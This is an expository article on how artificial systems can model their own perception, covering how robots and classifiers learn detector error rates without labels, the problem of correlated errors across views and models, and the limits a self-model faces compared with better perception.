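# Self-modelling and the representation of one's own representations as a route to robustness in artificial systems

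## What does it mean for a system to represent its own representations?

Self-modelling in artificial systems means giving a machine a model of some part of itself, such as its vision software, attention or body, to use while it runs. Researchers have proposed it as a way to keep machines working when their perception goes wrong. For example, a household robot's camera software might report an umbrella by the door when there is only a coat stand. A second component keeps a record of the software's past reports, in which many umbrella reports are marked as false. The robot therefore gives the new report little weight and carries on, although the camera software itself has not improved and will make the same mistake again.

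A *first-order representation* is an internal state about the world, such as "There is an umbrella by the door." A *higher-order representation* is an internal state about a first-order representation, such as "My umbrella reports are often false." Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025) make the same distinction for brains in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*. They say a higher-order state can be about how strong a first-order signal is, how noisy it is, or whether it came from the world or the imagination. Despite the similar name, higher-order representation is different from "higher cognition", such as switching between tasks.

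The *perceptual system* is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into first-order representations. A *self-model* is a model of some part of a system, held and used by that system. An engineer's spreadsheet of the detector's mistakes could contain the same numbers as the robot's record, but it would not be a self-model because the robot never uses it. For object detectors, these numbers are usually the hallucination rate (how often the detector reports an object that is not there) and the miss rate (how often it fails to report an object that is in view). MetaCOG, for example, is a system that learns both rates for its own detector without access to the right answers.

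*Robustness* is how little performance falls when something degrades the input, the environment or the system itself. A more accurate system can be less robust. For example, a detector that is right 95% of the time by day and 50% at dusk is more accurate by day than one that is right 80% and 75% of the time, but it is much less robust because its accuracy falls by 45 percentage points at dusk rather than 5.

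### Noise, bias and confidence scores

Perceptual errors can be random or systematic. Random noise makes a robot's estimate of its distance from a door vary from frame to frame, and the error in one frame does not help predict the error in the next. Averaging ten such readings cuts the typical error to about a third, but it does not remove systematic bias. A detector that mistakes a coat stand for an umbrella will do so in all ten frames, and their agreement will look like good evidence. A robot can correct for this bias if its self-model has learned the pattern. With random noise, it can learn only the amount, which at least helps it decide how long to look. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, count ambiguity as a further source of uncertainty. For example, the line drawing known as the Necker cube fits more than one solid object,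 so even a noiseless camera could not determine which one it depicts.

Many detectors attach a confidence score to each report, say 0.9 for the umbrella. This score is at most one part of a self-model, because it applies to a single detection and is not kept afterwards. It doesn't record that the detector has been right about half the time when it gave an umbrella 0.9, and nearly always when it gave a chair the same score. A lasting model of the system's own perception has to store such facts and apply them to later detections. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, meaning that confidence matched how often the detector was right, such a model would add little on this point, at least until conditions changed.

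Peters and Azimi Asrari put the same distinction in the form of Bayes' rule:

p(uncertainty | estimate) ∝ p(estimate | uncertainty) × p(uncertainty)

Here "uncertainty" is how unreliable the first-order representation actually is, and "estimate" is the system's momentary reading of that unreliability. The last factor is the lasting model, which represents what the system has learned about how unreliable it tends to be in similar conditions. They offer this as a hypothesis about brains, and nearly all the experiments they review measure only the combined result on the left, usually as a person's reported confidence. Their argument for the last factor does not depend on Bayes, because any system needs some benchmark to tell whether its current doubt is large or small by its own standards.

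### What a self-model can be about

Self-models differ in what they model and in what access they have to it. A self-model with *black-box access* receives only a component's outputs. It can learn the component's error rates from them, but an outsider with the same log of outputs could learn them equally well. A self-model with internal access reads states that the outputs do not reveal. Some roboticists use an *introspection function*, which learns to predict a perception algorithm's error from the algorithm's input and so needs neither kind of access.

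Not every self-model represents a representation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives a usable strict test, taken from the philosophy of introspection, which requires the content of the higher-order state to attribute a property to a first-order representation. The table applies that test to the usual targets.

| Target | Example of content | Access that can suffice | Strictly a representation of a representation? |
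|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | "My umbrella reports are often false" | Black-box outputs | Yes |
| Current uncertainty | "This report is shaky" | Outputs or internal states | Yes, if the state tracks the uncertainty and not merely a cause of it, such as darkness |
| Location of attention | "My attention is on the doorway" | Internal states | Borderline: attention is a process that acts on representations |
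| Hidden activations (the intermediate numbers inside a neural network) | "This unit will be at 0.7 on the next step" | Internal states | Only if the system treats the number as a description of its own state |
| Body | "My left arm is 40 cm long" | Body sensors and motor commands | No: the body is part of the world |

A network that predicts its own hidden activations does not necessarily represent its own representations, although it looks like the clearest example. Singh and colleagues point out that every computation in a language model (a neural network that predicts text) runs over hidden states. A model that classifies the sentiment of a film review uses its own hidden states, and nobody considers this introspection about sentiment representations. They compare the stricter notion of introspection to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas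 a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A network with an extra output that copies its activations has the values, but whether it also has descriptions of them depends on what the rest of the network does with that output.

Representing one's own body does not amount to representing one's own representations, because a belief can be about oneself without being about a representation. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, imagine a robot named JP-B4 that is leaking oil. Its belief "JP-B4 is leaking oil" is about itself, but it is first-order. A belief can also be about a representation without being about oneself. Robots that share their knowledge need entries such as "KQ-C5 believes there is a tiger nearby", which represent another robot's beliefs. Without them, a robot in the path of a train might stand still to avoid a tiger that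 is near a different robot.

Anderson and Perlis also use JP-B4 to argue that a state is about oneself because it connects to one's own actions in the right way, not because of its label. Suppose the robot's repair routine takes a name, finds the robot with that name, grabs it and tows it to the shop. If this robot believes "I am leaking oil", it will search for something called "I". If the routine is rewritten so that the name "JP-B4" makes the robot drive itself to the shop, then "JP-B4" refers to the robot itself in the sense that matters, and the robot doesn't need the word "I". By the same reasoning, a file of error rates headed "my detector" is not really a self-model if it never affects how the umbrella robot acts.

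### Why a correlate is not yet a representation

Current uncertainty is the entry in the table that is hard to classify. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) describes a pedestrian who distrusts their own estimate of when a car will arrive because it is dark. Two descriptions fit this behaviour. The pedestrian may represent their uncertainty about the car, and uncertainty, as Walker and colleagues stress, is a property of an observer's beliefs. Or they may have simply learned to discount such estimates in the dark, in which case the brain represents darkness, a fact about the street that doesn't depend on any observer, and nothing about its own estimates.

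The difference matters for robustness. A variable in the umbrella robot that rises as the image dims will correlate with detector error, and it will protect the robot at dusk but not in fog or when the lens is scratched. A variable that tracked the detector's unreliability itself would rise in all three conditions.

Walker and colleagues collect four criteria that neuroscientists use to assess claims of this kind. Suppose some neural activity is said to represent uncertainty about the tilt of a striped pattern. The activity should change when the uncertainty changes (sensitivity), and it should do so even when the contrast of the image is fixed (specificity), because low contrast causes uncertainty and is easy to mistake for it. It should not change when something irrelevant changes and the uncertainty stays the same (invariance). It should also affect what the animal does (functionality).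 Each criterion can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), which applies the same four to representation in general, does not rank them as stronger or weaker evidence.

Holding one cause of uncertainty fixed is not enough to show that a state represents the uncertainty itself. In an experiment on monkeys, Walker and colleagues kept contrast constant and found that activity in the visual cortex still predicted how uncertain the animals' choices were. Lippl and colleagues reply that the neurons might represent the monkey's *estimate* of contrast, which varies from trial to trial even when the contrast does not. They propose testing for "source invariance" by combining several causes of uncertainty, such as rain and darkness, in different proportions that leave the observer equally unsure, and checking whether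 the state is the same each time. They add that the state should be specific to one feature, so that doubt about a car's speed is separable from doubt about its distance. They concede that there is no definite number of causes one must try, but say that more is better, especially if the causes have nothing else in common.

Requiring that the rest of the system use the representation rules out information that an experimenter can decode but the system ignores. This use also explains why a system would have a general uncertainty signal. With separate signals for rain and darkness, it must learn a response to every combination for every task, while a single uncertainty signal carries over. Lippl and colleagues turn this into a further test. An experimenter observes how a subject handles uncertainty in one task, infers what the subject assumes about the world, and predicts the subject's choices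 in a second task with different rewards. If the predictions hold, they greatly strengthen the case that the subject has a real probability estimate rather than a rule of thumb that fits one task.

Showing that an internal state affects a system's behaviour does not show that the system represents that state either. Peters and Azimi Asrari discuss brain-imaging work that decoded sensory uncertainty from the visual cortex and found that people's choices varied more when it was high. The experimenters concluded that people monitor their own uncertainty. But a noisy signal makes choices more variable whether or not anything monitors the noise, so the result shows that first-order uncertainty affects choices but does not establish a higher-order representation of it. Singh and colleagues make a similar point with a one-line program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall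 size of the activations passes a threshold. The program's reports would be accurate and caused by the internal state, but Singh and colleagues deny that it monitors the state as such.

Researchers disagree about how much more to require, most sharply over language models. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires only a causal chain from the internal state to the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires that the chain not pass through the model's own written output, and that the model register the fact about its state before or while reporting it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts those requirements and traces internal components that affect whether and where a model reports tampering with its activations. It concludes that the model processes information about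 its state and regulates the report before answering. Singh and colleagues, working before that study appeared, want evidence of a second-order process separable from the first-order one. The weaker standard is often enough for an engineer, since a threshold rule that catches real faults is useful, but the stricter one helps when conditions change and the rule stops tracking the fault.

### Where the idea comes from

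The oldest root of this idea is in cybernetics. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes a regulator whose actions R combine with events S in the rest of the system to produce outcomes Z. It defines regulation as optimal when the entropy (the spread) of Z is as low as possible. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in response to a given event must lead to the same outcome. If they led to different outcomes, shifting probability towards whichever was already more common would lower the entropy. The regulator can therefore use a single action for each event without raising the entropy, which gives a mapping from S to R. The paper calls this mapping a model.

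Conant and Ashby's proof establishes less than their paper's title claims. They note that it covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and that others may do just as well while being "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement that covers every good regulator, but their model is a set of beliefs that an outside observer can consistently attribute to the agent, and it may be trivial. Their theorem is also hard to use as a basis for self-models, because the model it guarantees is a model of the environment even when the agent regulates its own internal state. Either theorem leads to a model of the agent's own perception only if the designer treats the perceptual system as the thing to regulate, which neither proof requires.

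Philosophy of mind supplied the vocabulary for describing representations of representations. David Armstrong and William Lycan described introspection as an inner sense that scans first-order states, and David Rosenthal described it as a thought about them. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a percept is conscious when the right higher-order state accompanies it. The engineering proposal does not depend on whether these theories are correct.

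In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Anderson and Perlis called brittleness, the tendency of systems to fail outright when circumstances stray slightly from the specification, arguably the most important problem in artificial intelligence. They proposed a *metacognitive loop*, in which the system notes an anomaly, assesses it and guides a response into place. One of their examples is a driverless vehicle in a desert race that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. Checking whether it was moving forward as expected would have been a first step towards solving the problem, even with the fence still invisible. When two beliefs contradict each other at one step in their reasoning software, the software produces a statement at the next step that those beliefs conflict, which is a higher-order representation. In *The Metacognitive Loop*, Haidarian, Dinalankara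 and colleagues later argued that a finite set of strategies for handling anomalies would be enough, with no need to foresee each failure.

Anderson and Perlis aimed for "perturbation tolerance", meaning quick recovery after a change, which is a little different from avoiding failure in the first place. Their clearest test put ordinary reinforcement learners, programs that learn from reward by trial and error, in an eight-by-eight grid with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 moves, the experimenters abruptly changed the rewards' values. The bigger the change, the worse the ordinary learners did. A crude loop that relearned everything after three violated expectations beat them when the change was large. A subtler loop, which chose between ignoring the anomaly, adjusting and relearning, did best overall, though it underperformed on medium-sized changes. The expectations in that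 experiment concerned rewards and the time between them, not the reliability of the learner's perception, so the result supports self-monitoring in general but doesn't test the umbrella robot's case.

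## How can a model of one's own perception make up for noise?

A system that knows how its detector goes wrong can draw better conclusions from the same faulty detections. The argument for this has four premises:

1. How strongly a detection supports a claim about the world depends on how likely the perceptual system was to produce that detection in each possible state of the world.
2. Those likelihoods are facts about the perceptual system, such as how often it misses or hallucinates an umbrella.
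3. The larger system can learn them well enough, even if nobody tells it which detections were right.
4. It can use them when it forms beliefs and acts.

A system with a good enough self-model can therefore be right more often than one that receives the same detections and treats them all as correct.

The dependence on likelihoods comes straight from Bayes' rule:

P(world | detections) ∝ P(detections | world) × P(world)

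The last factor is what the system believed before it looked. The middle factor is the probability that the perceptual system would produce these detections if the world were in a given state. This is a model of perception because it describes how the detector responds to, say, an umbrella or an empty doorway. *Learning a metacognition for object perception* (Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) defines a "metacognition" as a function that gives the probability that the visual system would produce a given percept from a given state of the world. A robot that believes every detection implicitly has such a function, one in which the detector never misses or hallucinates anything. So a robot can't avoid assuming something about its own perception, and in practice it matters how good that assumption is.

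### The same detections, opposite conclusions

Suppose the household robot's detector reports an umbrella in the doorway in 4 out of 10 frames. The prior odds are 1 to 1, meaning an umbrella was as likely as not before the robot looked. Assume for now that the frames are independent given the scene, which means that, whether or not there is an umbrella, an error in one frame doesn't change the chance of an error in another.

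Let h be the hit rate, which is 1 minus the miss rate, and let f be the false-alarm rate, which is the hallucination rate in frames without an umbrella. Each frame with a report multiplies the odds by h/f, and each frame without a report multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − f). After 4 reports in 10 frames, the odds that the umbrella is present are

(h/f)⁴ × ((1 − h)/(1 − f))⁶

| | Detector A | Detector B |
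|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Effect of a report on the odds | × 3 | × 20 |
| Effect of a frame without a report | × 0.14 | × 0.61 |
| Odds for "present" after 4 reports in 10 frames | 0.0007 to 1 | 8,400 to 1 |
| Reports in 10 frames needed to favour "present" | 7 | 2 |

If two detectors each report an umbrella four times out of ten, the right conclusion depends on each detector's error rates. Detector A would hardly ever miss a real umbrella six times out of ten, so its four reports are probably false alarms. Detector B misses most umbrellas but rarely reports one that isn't there, so its four reports are strong evidence of an umbrella.

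A majority rule, which accepts an object if the detector reports it in more than half the frames, gives the answer "absent" for both detectors. With even prior odds, that rule is best only if the detector is as likely to miss an object as to hallucinate it. Berke and colleagues compared the majority rule with MetaGen, a program that learns a detector's miss and false-alarm rates, on 35,000 simulated detectors. MetaGen's average accuracy was 85.6%, against 80.3% for the majority rule. The average gap is small because most of the simulated detections had little noise, and the majority rule is nearly perfect when noise is low. At the noise level where the gap was widest, MetaGen scored 58.9% and the majority rule 19.2%. MetaGen did better because it sometimes rejected objects reported in most frames and accepted objects reported in only a few.

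A self-model cannot restore information that the detector has lost. If the detector's hit rate equals its false-alarm rate, every frame multiplies the odds by 1, so the self-model does not help.

### Combining two sensors

The same reasoning applies to quantities. Suppose the robot measures its distance from the door with two sensors. Both are right on average and their errors are independent, but the error variance (the average squared error) is 1 cm² for one and 9 cm² for the other. If the robot simply averages the two readings, the error variance is (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5 cm², which is worse than using the better sensor alone.

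The best weights are proportional to the inverse of each variance, which here gives 0.9 to the good sensor and 0.1 to the bad one. The variance of the result is then

0.9² × 1 + 0.1² × 9 = 0.9

This is only slightly better than the good sensor's own variance of 1, so most of the benefit comes from preventing the bad sensor from making the estimate worse. The robot needs to know which sensor is which. If it swapped the two variances, the result would have a variance of 7.3, much worse than if it had no self-model and weighted the sensors equally.

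### Learning error rates without the truth

A robot that knew what was in each scene could find its detector's error rates by counting mistakes. Without that knowledge, a single look at each scene is not enough to determine them. Suppose the detector reports an umbrella in 60% of scenes. It might be perfect, with umbrellas in 60% of the scenes. Or every scene might contain an umbrella and the detector might have a hit rate of 0.6, or no scene might contain one and it might have a false-alarm rate of 0.6. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) plots the explanations that fit such data equally well, which form a twisted surface.

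Agreement between several observers narrows this down. If the observers' errors are independent given the truth, then only the truth can make their reports agree more than chance would. Let p be the share of scenes that contain an umbrella. The covariance between the reports of observers 1 and 2, which measures how much more often they both report an umbrella than they would by chance, is

c₁₂ = p(1 − p)(h₁ − f₁)(h₂ − f₂)

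A third observer adds two more covariances, and combining them isolates the first observer:

c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = p(1 − p)(h₁ − f₁)²

The remaining data, including how often all three report an umbrella together, are then enough to separate h, f and p.

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reaches the same minimum of three by counting. With R observers there are 2R + 1 unknowns (two error rates for each observer, plus p), and the data supply 2ᴿ − 1 independent frequencies. Two observers give 3 frequencies for 5 unknowns, and three give 7 for 7. Three looks by one detector are also enough if its error rates stay the same from look to look, because there are then only 3 unknowns and 3 independent frequencies.

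Walter and Irwig give the example of chest X-rays from 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently judged whether each X-ray showed thickening of the lining of the lungs, and there was no definitive diagnosis to check them against. From the pattern of agreement alone, Walter and Irwig estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition, that the readers missed 24% to 36% of cases, and that they wrongly reported it in 1% to 3.5% of men without it.

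The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which deals with errors in patients' records. They studied five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Their model gives each observer a *confusion matrix*, a table with the probability of each answer for each true state. It can therefore represent not only how often an anaesthetist is wrong but which ratings they tend to confuse. The algorithm works as follows:

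1. Guess the true state of each patient, for example from the majority opinion.
2. Treat the guesses as true and work out each observer's error rates.
3. Put those error rates into Bayes' rule and revise the guesses, so that more reliable observers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The guesses are probabilities, so a patient whose state is uncertain counts partly towards each possible state. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) lists this model among the most influential in crowdsourcing, where many unreliable workers label the same items. It also notes that the model depends on the workers' answers being independent once the true label is fixed.

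A robot usually has one detector and many views, so it needs some reason to treat those views as looks at the same thing. Object permanence, the assumption that objects continue to exist when they are out of view or undetected, supplies it. In an illustration of Berke and colleagues', a detector sees one scene from three viewpoints. It reports a cone all three times, a cylinder twice and a sphere once. If the contents of the scene didn't change, the likeliest explanation is that there is a cone and a cylinder but no sphere. MetaGen therefore lowers its estimate of how often the detector misses cones, and raises its estimates of how often it misses cylinders and hallucinates spheres. It infers the scenes W and the error rates V together:

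P(V, W₁, …, W_T | D₁, …, D_T) ∝ P(V) × ∏ₜ P(Dₜ | Wₜ, V) × P(Wₜ)

Here Dₜ stands for all the detections from scene t. The error rates V are the same in every scene, so what the program learns from one scene helps it interpret the next. *MetaCOG* (Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues, 2021) describes the program's successor, which works in three dimensions and adds the constraint that two objects can't occupy the same place.

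### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Even unlimited data from perfectly independent observers leave one ambiguity. Suppose there is an umbrella in 30% of scenes, and the detector has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Swapping "present" and "absent" throughout gives a second model, in which there is an umbrella in 70% of scenes and the detector has a hit rate of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.8. Every sequence of reports has the same probability under both models, so extra frames cannot distinguish them. The formula for three observers leaves the same ambiguity, because it gives the square of h₁ − f₁ but not its sign. The number of equivalent models grows with the number of categories. Swartz and colleagues show that m categories can be relabelled in m! ways (6 for three, 24 for four), all of which fit equally well.

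To break the tie, the robot needs an assumption that it didn't learn from its detections. The mildest is that the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, so a reported umbrella is at least some evidence of a real one. Swartz and colleagues also consider a stronger constraint, that the right answer is more probable than any wrong answer whatever the true state is. This would rule out Detector B, which misses 60% of umbrellas but is still very informative. An assumption about the world can also break the tie, for instance that fewer than half of all doorways have an umbrella. Object permanence alone can't break it, because an umbrella's absence persists just as its presence does.

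It is nearly always safe to assume that a detector already trained on labelled pictures will do better than chance. Learning its error rates "without the truth" therefore means learning them without labels for the new scenes, while still relying on that earlier training.

### When errors repeat

Assuming that frames are independent is much riskier. Suppose Detector A reports an umbrella in all 10 frames. If the frames are independent, the odds for an umbrella are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. But suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.3 because 30% of umbrella-free doorways contain a coat stand that fools the detector every time, and that hits and misses also repeat from frame to frame. Ten frames then provide no more evidence than one, and the odds are only 3 to 1. The error rates per frame are the same in both cases, so a self-model must also represent how errors are correlated across frames to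 distinguish them.

Object permanence makes this problem worse. Because MetaCOG treats hallucinations as independent of each other, it has no basis for rejecting one that stays in one place and reappears from every viewpoint, just as a real object would.

*BayesPath* (Wong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system in which repeated errors do a lot of damage. The system diagnoses tissue from very large microscope images by examining one region after another, using a ready-made vision-language model to describe each region. On a task with 30 types of cancer, 44% of the views favoured lung adenocarcinoma, but only 5% of the slides had that diagnosis. Wong and colleagues first corrected for the system's general preference for some answers and multiplied the evidence from all the views as if they were independent. This method, naive Bayes, was right 36% of the time on the cancer task,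 and its average confidence on the five tasks ranged from 89% to 99%. When they gave it sixteen copies of a single view, between 31% and 59% of its answers on the classification tasks changed, although the copies added no information.

BayesPath limits the evidence so that all the views of a slide together count as at most one observation. This limit raised accuracy on the cancer task from 36% to 73%. It isn't learned and depends only on the maximum number of views. The confusion matrix, which BayesPath learns, added 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points on the three classification tasks. So most of the gain came from a fixed correction for repeated views, and little came from learning which errors the model makes.

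*Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (Velez, Hemann and colleagues, 2014) takes a finer approach for a robot that looks for doors and signs. In the simpler of its two models, a frame's influence on the robot's belief grows in proportion to the distance from earlier viewpoints, from nothing at a place where the robot has already looked to full weight at 3 metres. Velez and colleagues tested the more elaborate model, which learns the correlations, in a simulation with two signs and two decoys. Of the objects that the robot accepted as signs, 93% were real signs, compared with 54% for a planner that treated the frames as independent. They attribute the difference to the second planner's overconfidence, but the two planners also searched for routes differently. With one sign and one decoy, the figures were 24% and 20%, which is no clear difference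 over 20 trials. Neither model would help with a coat stand that fools the detector from every side, since both assume that errors become independent as the robot moves away from earlier viewpoints.

Groups of observers have the same problem. If the errors of n observers have an average correlation of ρ, their combined vote is worth about as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observers. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of three language models that made calls on shares, so the three were worth 1.03 voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

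Models can also make the same specific mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper's conclusion that no method can recover the right answers without supervision goes further than its evidence. A majority vote counts every model equally, and a method like Dawid and Skene's might at least have learned to give the better models more weight.

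But correlated errors also corrupt such a method's estimates of the error rates. Observers who make the same mistakes agree more often than their accuracy warrants, so the model overestimates how accurate they are. Walter and Irwig note that a good observer can even look worse than the rest because the others err together. In their X-ray data, one reader appeared less accurate than the other two, and they concede that correlated errors between those two would also fit the results.

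Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, compares a latent class model's estimates with the results of a definitive test. The model used the agreement between three hearing tests on 666 people to estimate false-positive rates of 12.9%, 13.3% and 31.2%. The definitive test put the rates at 40.1%, 36.0% and 53.7%. The model also estimated that 54% of the people had impaired hearing, when the definitive figure was 42%. Such a model finds the hidden category that best accounts for the agreement between the tests, which may not be the condition they are meant to detect. If the tests all wrongly flag the same healthy people, the model can count those people as impaired and the tests as correct. Spencer shows that, under fairly general conditions, these models overstate the tests' accuracy.

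A system can partly check whether its assumptions hold. With four or more observers, the data contain more frequencies than the model has unknowns, so a poor fit suggests that some assumption has failed. Walter and Irwig caution that this check may miss real violations. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which plain majority voting is more accurate than Dawid and Skene's model, which doesn't distinguish between the two types of item in that case.

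### Four uses of a self-model

A system with a model of its own perception can use that model to reinterpret a detection, weight the detection, abstain from a judgement or look again, and BayesPath does all four.

Reinterpreting a detection means treating it as evidence for something other than what it names. BayesPath's components favour "lung" on 41% of views of ovarian cancer and 14% of views of uterine cancer, so a "lung" reading is evidence for ovarian over uterine cancer, by about 3 to 1. On slides in the cancer task where no view favoured the right diagnosis, the learned confusion matrix raised accuracy from 23% to 39%. Reinterpretation works only because the errors are systematic. Wong and colleagues learned the matrix from unlabelled slides with Dawid and Skene's method, and it correlated at 0.78 with the true confusions. They started from a separate image model's predictions for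 each slide, which ties the hidden categories to actual diagnoses and so deals with the swapping problem.

Weighting detections, as with the two distance sensors, changes how much each one counts but not which answer it supports. BayesPath can change that too, because it divides the score for each diagnosis by its average score on other slides. "Lung" comes up on nearly half of all views, so a "lung" reading is weak evidence about any particular slide. This correction alone improved the result on the cancer task by 15 percentage points.

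Sometimes the best response is to give no answer. If making a mistake is ten times as bad as asking a person, a robot should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. This rule is useful only if the robot's confidence is well calibrated, and poor calibration usually comes from repeated errors. On the 40% of cancer slides where BayesPath was most confident, it was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 71.6% for naive Bayes on the slides where that method was most confident. A hospital could send the slides BayesPath is less confident about to a pathologist.

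Looking again is worthwhile when a new view is likely to separate the remaining possibilities. BayesPath mostly examines new areas of tissue while many diagnoses are still possible, then turns to regions that would distinguish the leading candidates as the list narrows. At high magnification on the cancer task, 40.4% of the views it chose supported the right answer, compared with 23.8% when it chose views by their similarity to the question. The average gain in final accuracy over the five tasks was a modest 1.4 percentage points.

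For a robot, another look also takes time and energy. In trials with a robotic wheelchair, Velez and colleagues set a penalty equivalent to 16 metres of travel for a wrong decision about an object, and a bonus of the same size for a right one. Cutting the chance of a mistake from 30% to 10% therefore justified a detour of up to 6.4 metres. On one run, the detector reported two more doors when the wheelchair was almost at its goal. The wheelchair detoured to inspect them and correctly rejected both.

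## How does this differ from building better perception?

Adding a self-model doesn't improve the detector itself. An engineer whose robot keeps mistaking a coat stand for an umbrella, especially at dusk, could address the problem more directly by fitting a better camera, retraining the detector, rebuilding it to estimate its own uncertainty, or correcting its confidence scores afterwards. These remedies take time and money that could otherwise go into a self-model, but they don't all fix the same problem.

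| Response | What it changes | Data and access it needs | Under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensor | The signal that reaches the detector | New hardware, and usually a detector retrained for it | Helps wherever the new sensor still works |
| Retraining, or training with noise | The detector's weights | Labelled or deliberately corrupted pictures; access to the weights | Helps most with changes like those in training |
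| Built-in uncertainty | The network's outputs, or how many times it runs | Training data and access to the weights; extra computing for some methods | Can warn of unfamiliar input, but not reliably |
| Recalibration | The confidence scores only | Some labelled examples and the detector's scores | The correction goes stale and can do harm |
| Separate self-model | How the rest of the robot uses the detections | Repeated views, a second sensor or a record of errors; no access to the weights | Can relearn if such evidence keeps coming, but is wrong until it does |

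The last two rows overlap. Recalibration relies on a stored fact about how often the detector is right at a given score. A robot that holds and uses that fact has a very small self-model, sometimes just a single number.

### The limit on reinterpreting one detection

Suppose the object in the doorway is equally likely to be an umbrella or a coat stand. The detector reports an umbrella 90% of the time when the object is an umbrella and 60% of the time when it is a coat stand. When the detector reports an umbrella, the probability that the object is one is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If the detector's score is 0.9, a self-model can lower the robot's confidence to 60%, which matters when the robot decides whether to go and check. But the self-model does not improve the robot's best guess. With or without it, the robot should guess "umbrella" when the detector reports one and "coat stand" otherwise,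 and it will be right 65% of the time.

This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, which applies to any chain in which each step depends only on the one before. For the robot, the chain runs from the scene to the image, then to the detection, then to whatever the robot makes of the detection:

I(scene; image) ≥ I(scene; detection) ≥ I(scene; reinterpretation)

Here I is the mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the object, and the detection removes only 0.09 bits. If the image is clear enough for an ideal observer to be right 95% of the time, it contains about 0.71 bits of information about the object. Better perception could recover some of the missing 0.62 bits, but further processing of the detection alone could not.

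A self-model therefore improves the robot's guesses only if it adds other information, such as a prior. Suppose only 1 in 10 of these objects is an umbrella. A robot that accepts every report is right 45% of the time. A robot that uses the prior and the error rates calculates that an umbrella is still only 14% likely after an umbrella report, so it always guesses "coat stand" and is right 90% of the time. Most of this improvement comes from the prior, while the self-model shows that a report is too weak to outweigh it. Other frames and other sensors add evidence about the scene. An introspection function also avoids the limit on the detection, because it predicts errors from the image itself, but it is still subject to the limit on the image.

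The inequality describes what an ideal user could do with the information, and real users fall short of that. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves that no processing of the input can make an optimal classifier more accurate. It then studies a classifier trained on a limited number of examples, which estimates the centres of two clouds of data points and assigns each new point to the nearer centre. Turgeman and Tirer project the data onto fewer dimensions without moving the centres closer together, so the classifier has fewer dimensions in which to misjudge them. For one noise level and 100 labelled examples per class, their formula gives an error rate of 26% in 2,000 dimensions and 20% in 1,000. With unlimited examples, both would be 6.7%.

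Turgeman and Tirer found the same pattern with real image classifiers, which made fewer mistakes on noisy pictures after a separate network cleaned the pictures. The cleaning could not add information about what was in a picture, but it made the existing information easier to learn from. A robot that takes every detection at face value also uses information imperfectly, so a self-model can improve the robot's decisions even without adding information about the scene, as when it corrects the 0.9 to 60%.

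### Getting more out of the image

Engineers can try to recover the missing 0.62 bits directly by changing the network that processes the image. Two methods from 2026 do this by adding noise inside the network during training.

Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, work with models that answer questions about pictures. In these models, a vision encoder turns each patch of the picture into a vector, and a language model reads the vectors together with the question. Ordinary training rewards only the right text, so it shapes the model's handling of the picture indirectly. Parikh and colleagues add a second task:

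1. Corrupt some of the patch vectors. By default, 10% get random noise and a placeholder replaces another 2%. The noise goes mainly to visually prominent patches, and the placeholder to less prominent ones.
2. Run the language model on the damaged sequence.
3. Halfway through its layers, have a small decoder reconstruct the clean vectors for the damaged patches.
4. Train the model to reduce its errors on both the text and the reconstruction.

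The method uses the noise and the decoder only during training, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than before. Parikh and colleagues tested three models on 18 benchmarks and compared each with a version trained without the second task. The method improved 15 of the 18 scores for the first model, 18 for the second and 17 for the third. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about objects and how they relate to each other, the LLaVA model's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.5% with clean pictures and from 57.4% to 60.4% with very noisy ones. Noise therefore lowered its accuracy by 3.1 percentage points instead of 4.5, so the model became more robust as well as more accurate. This is a fair test because the training noise was in the model's internal vectors, not in the pictures.

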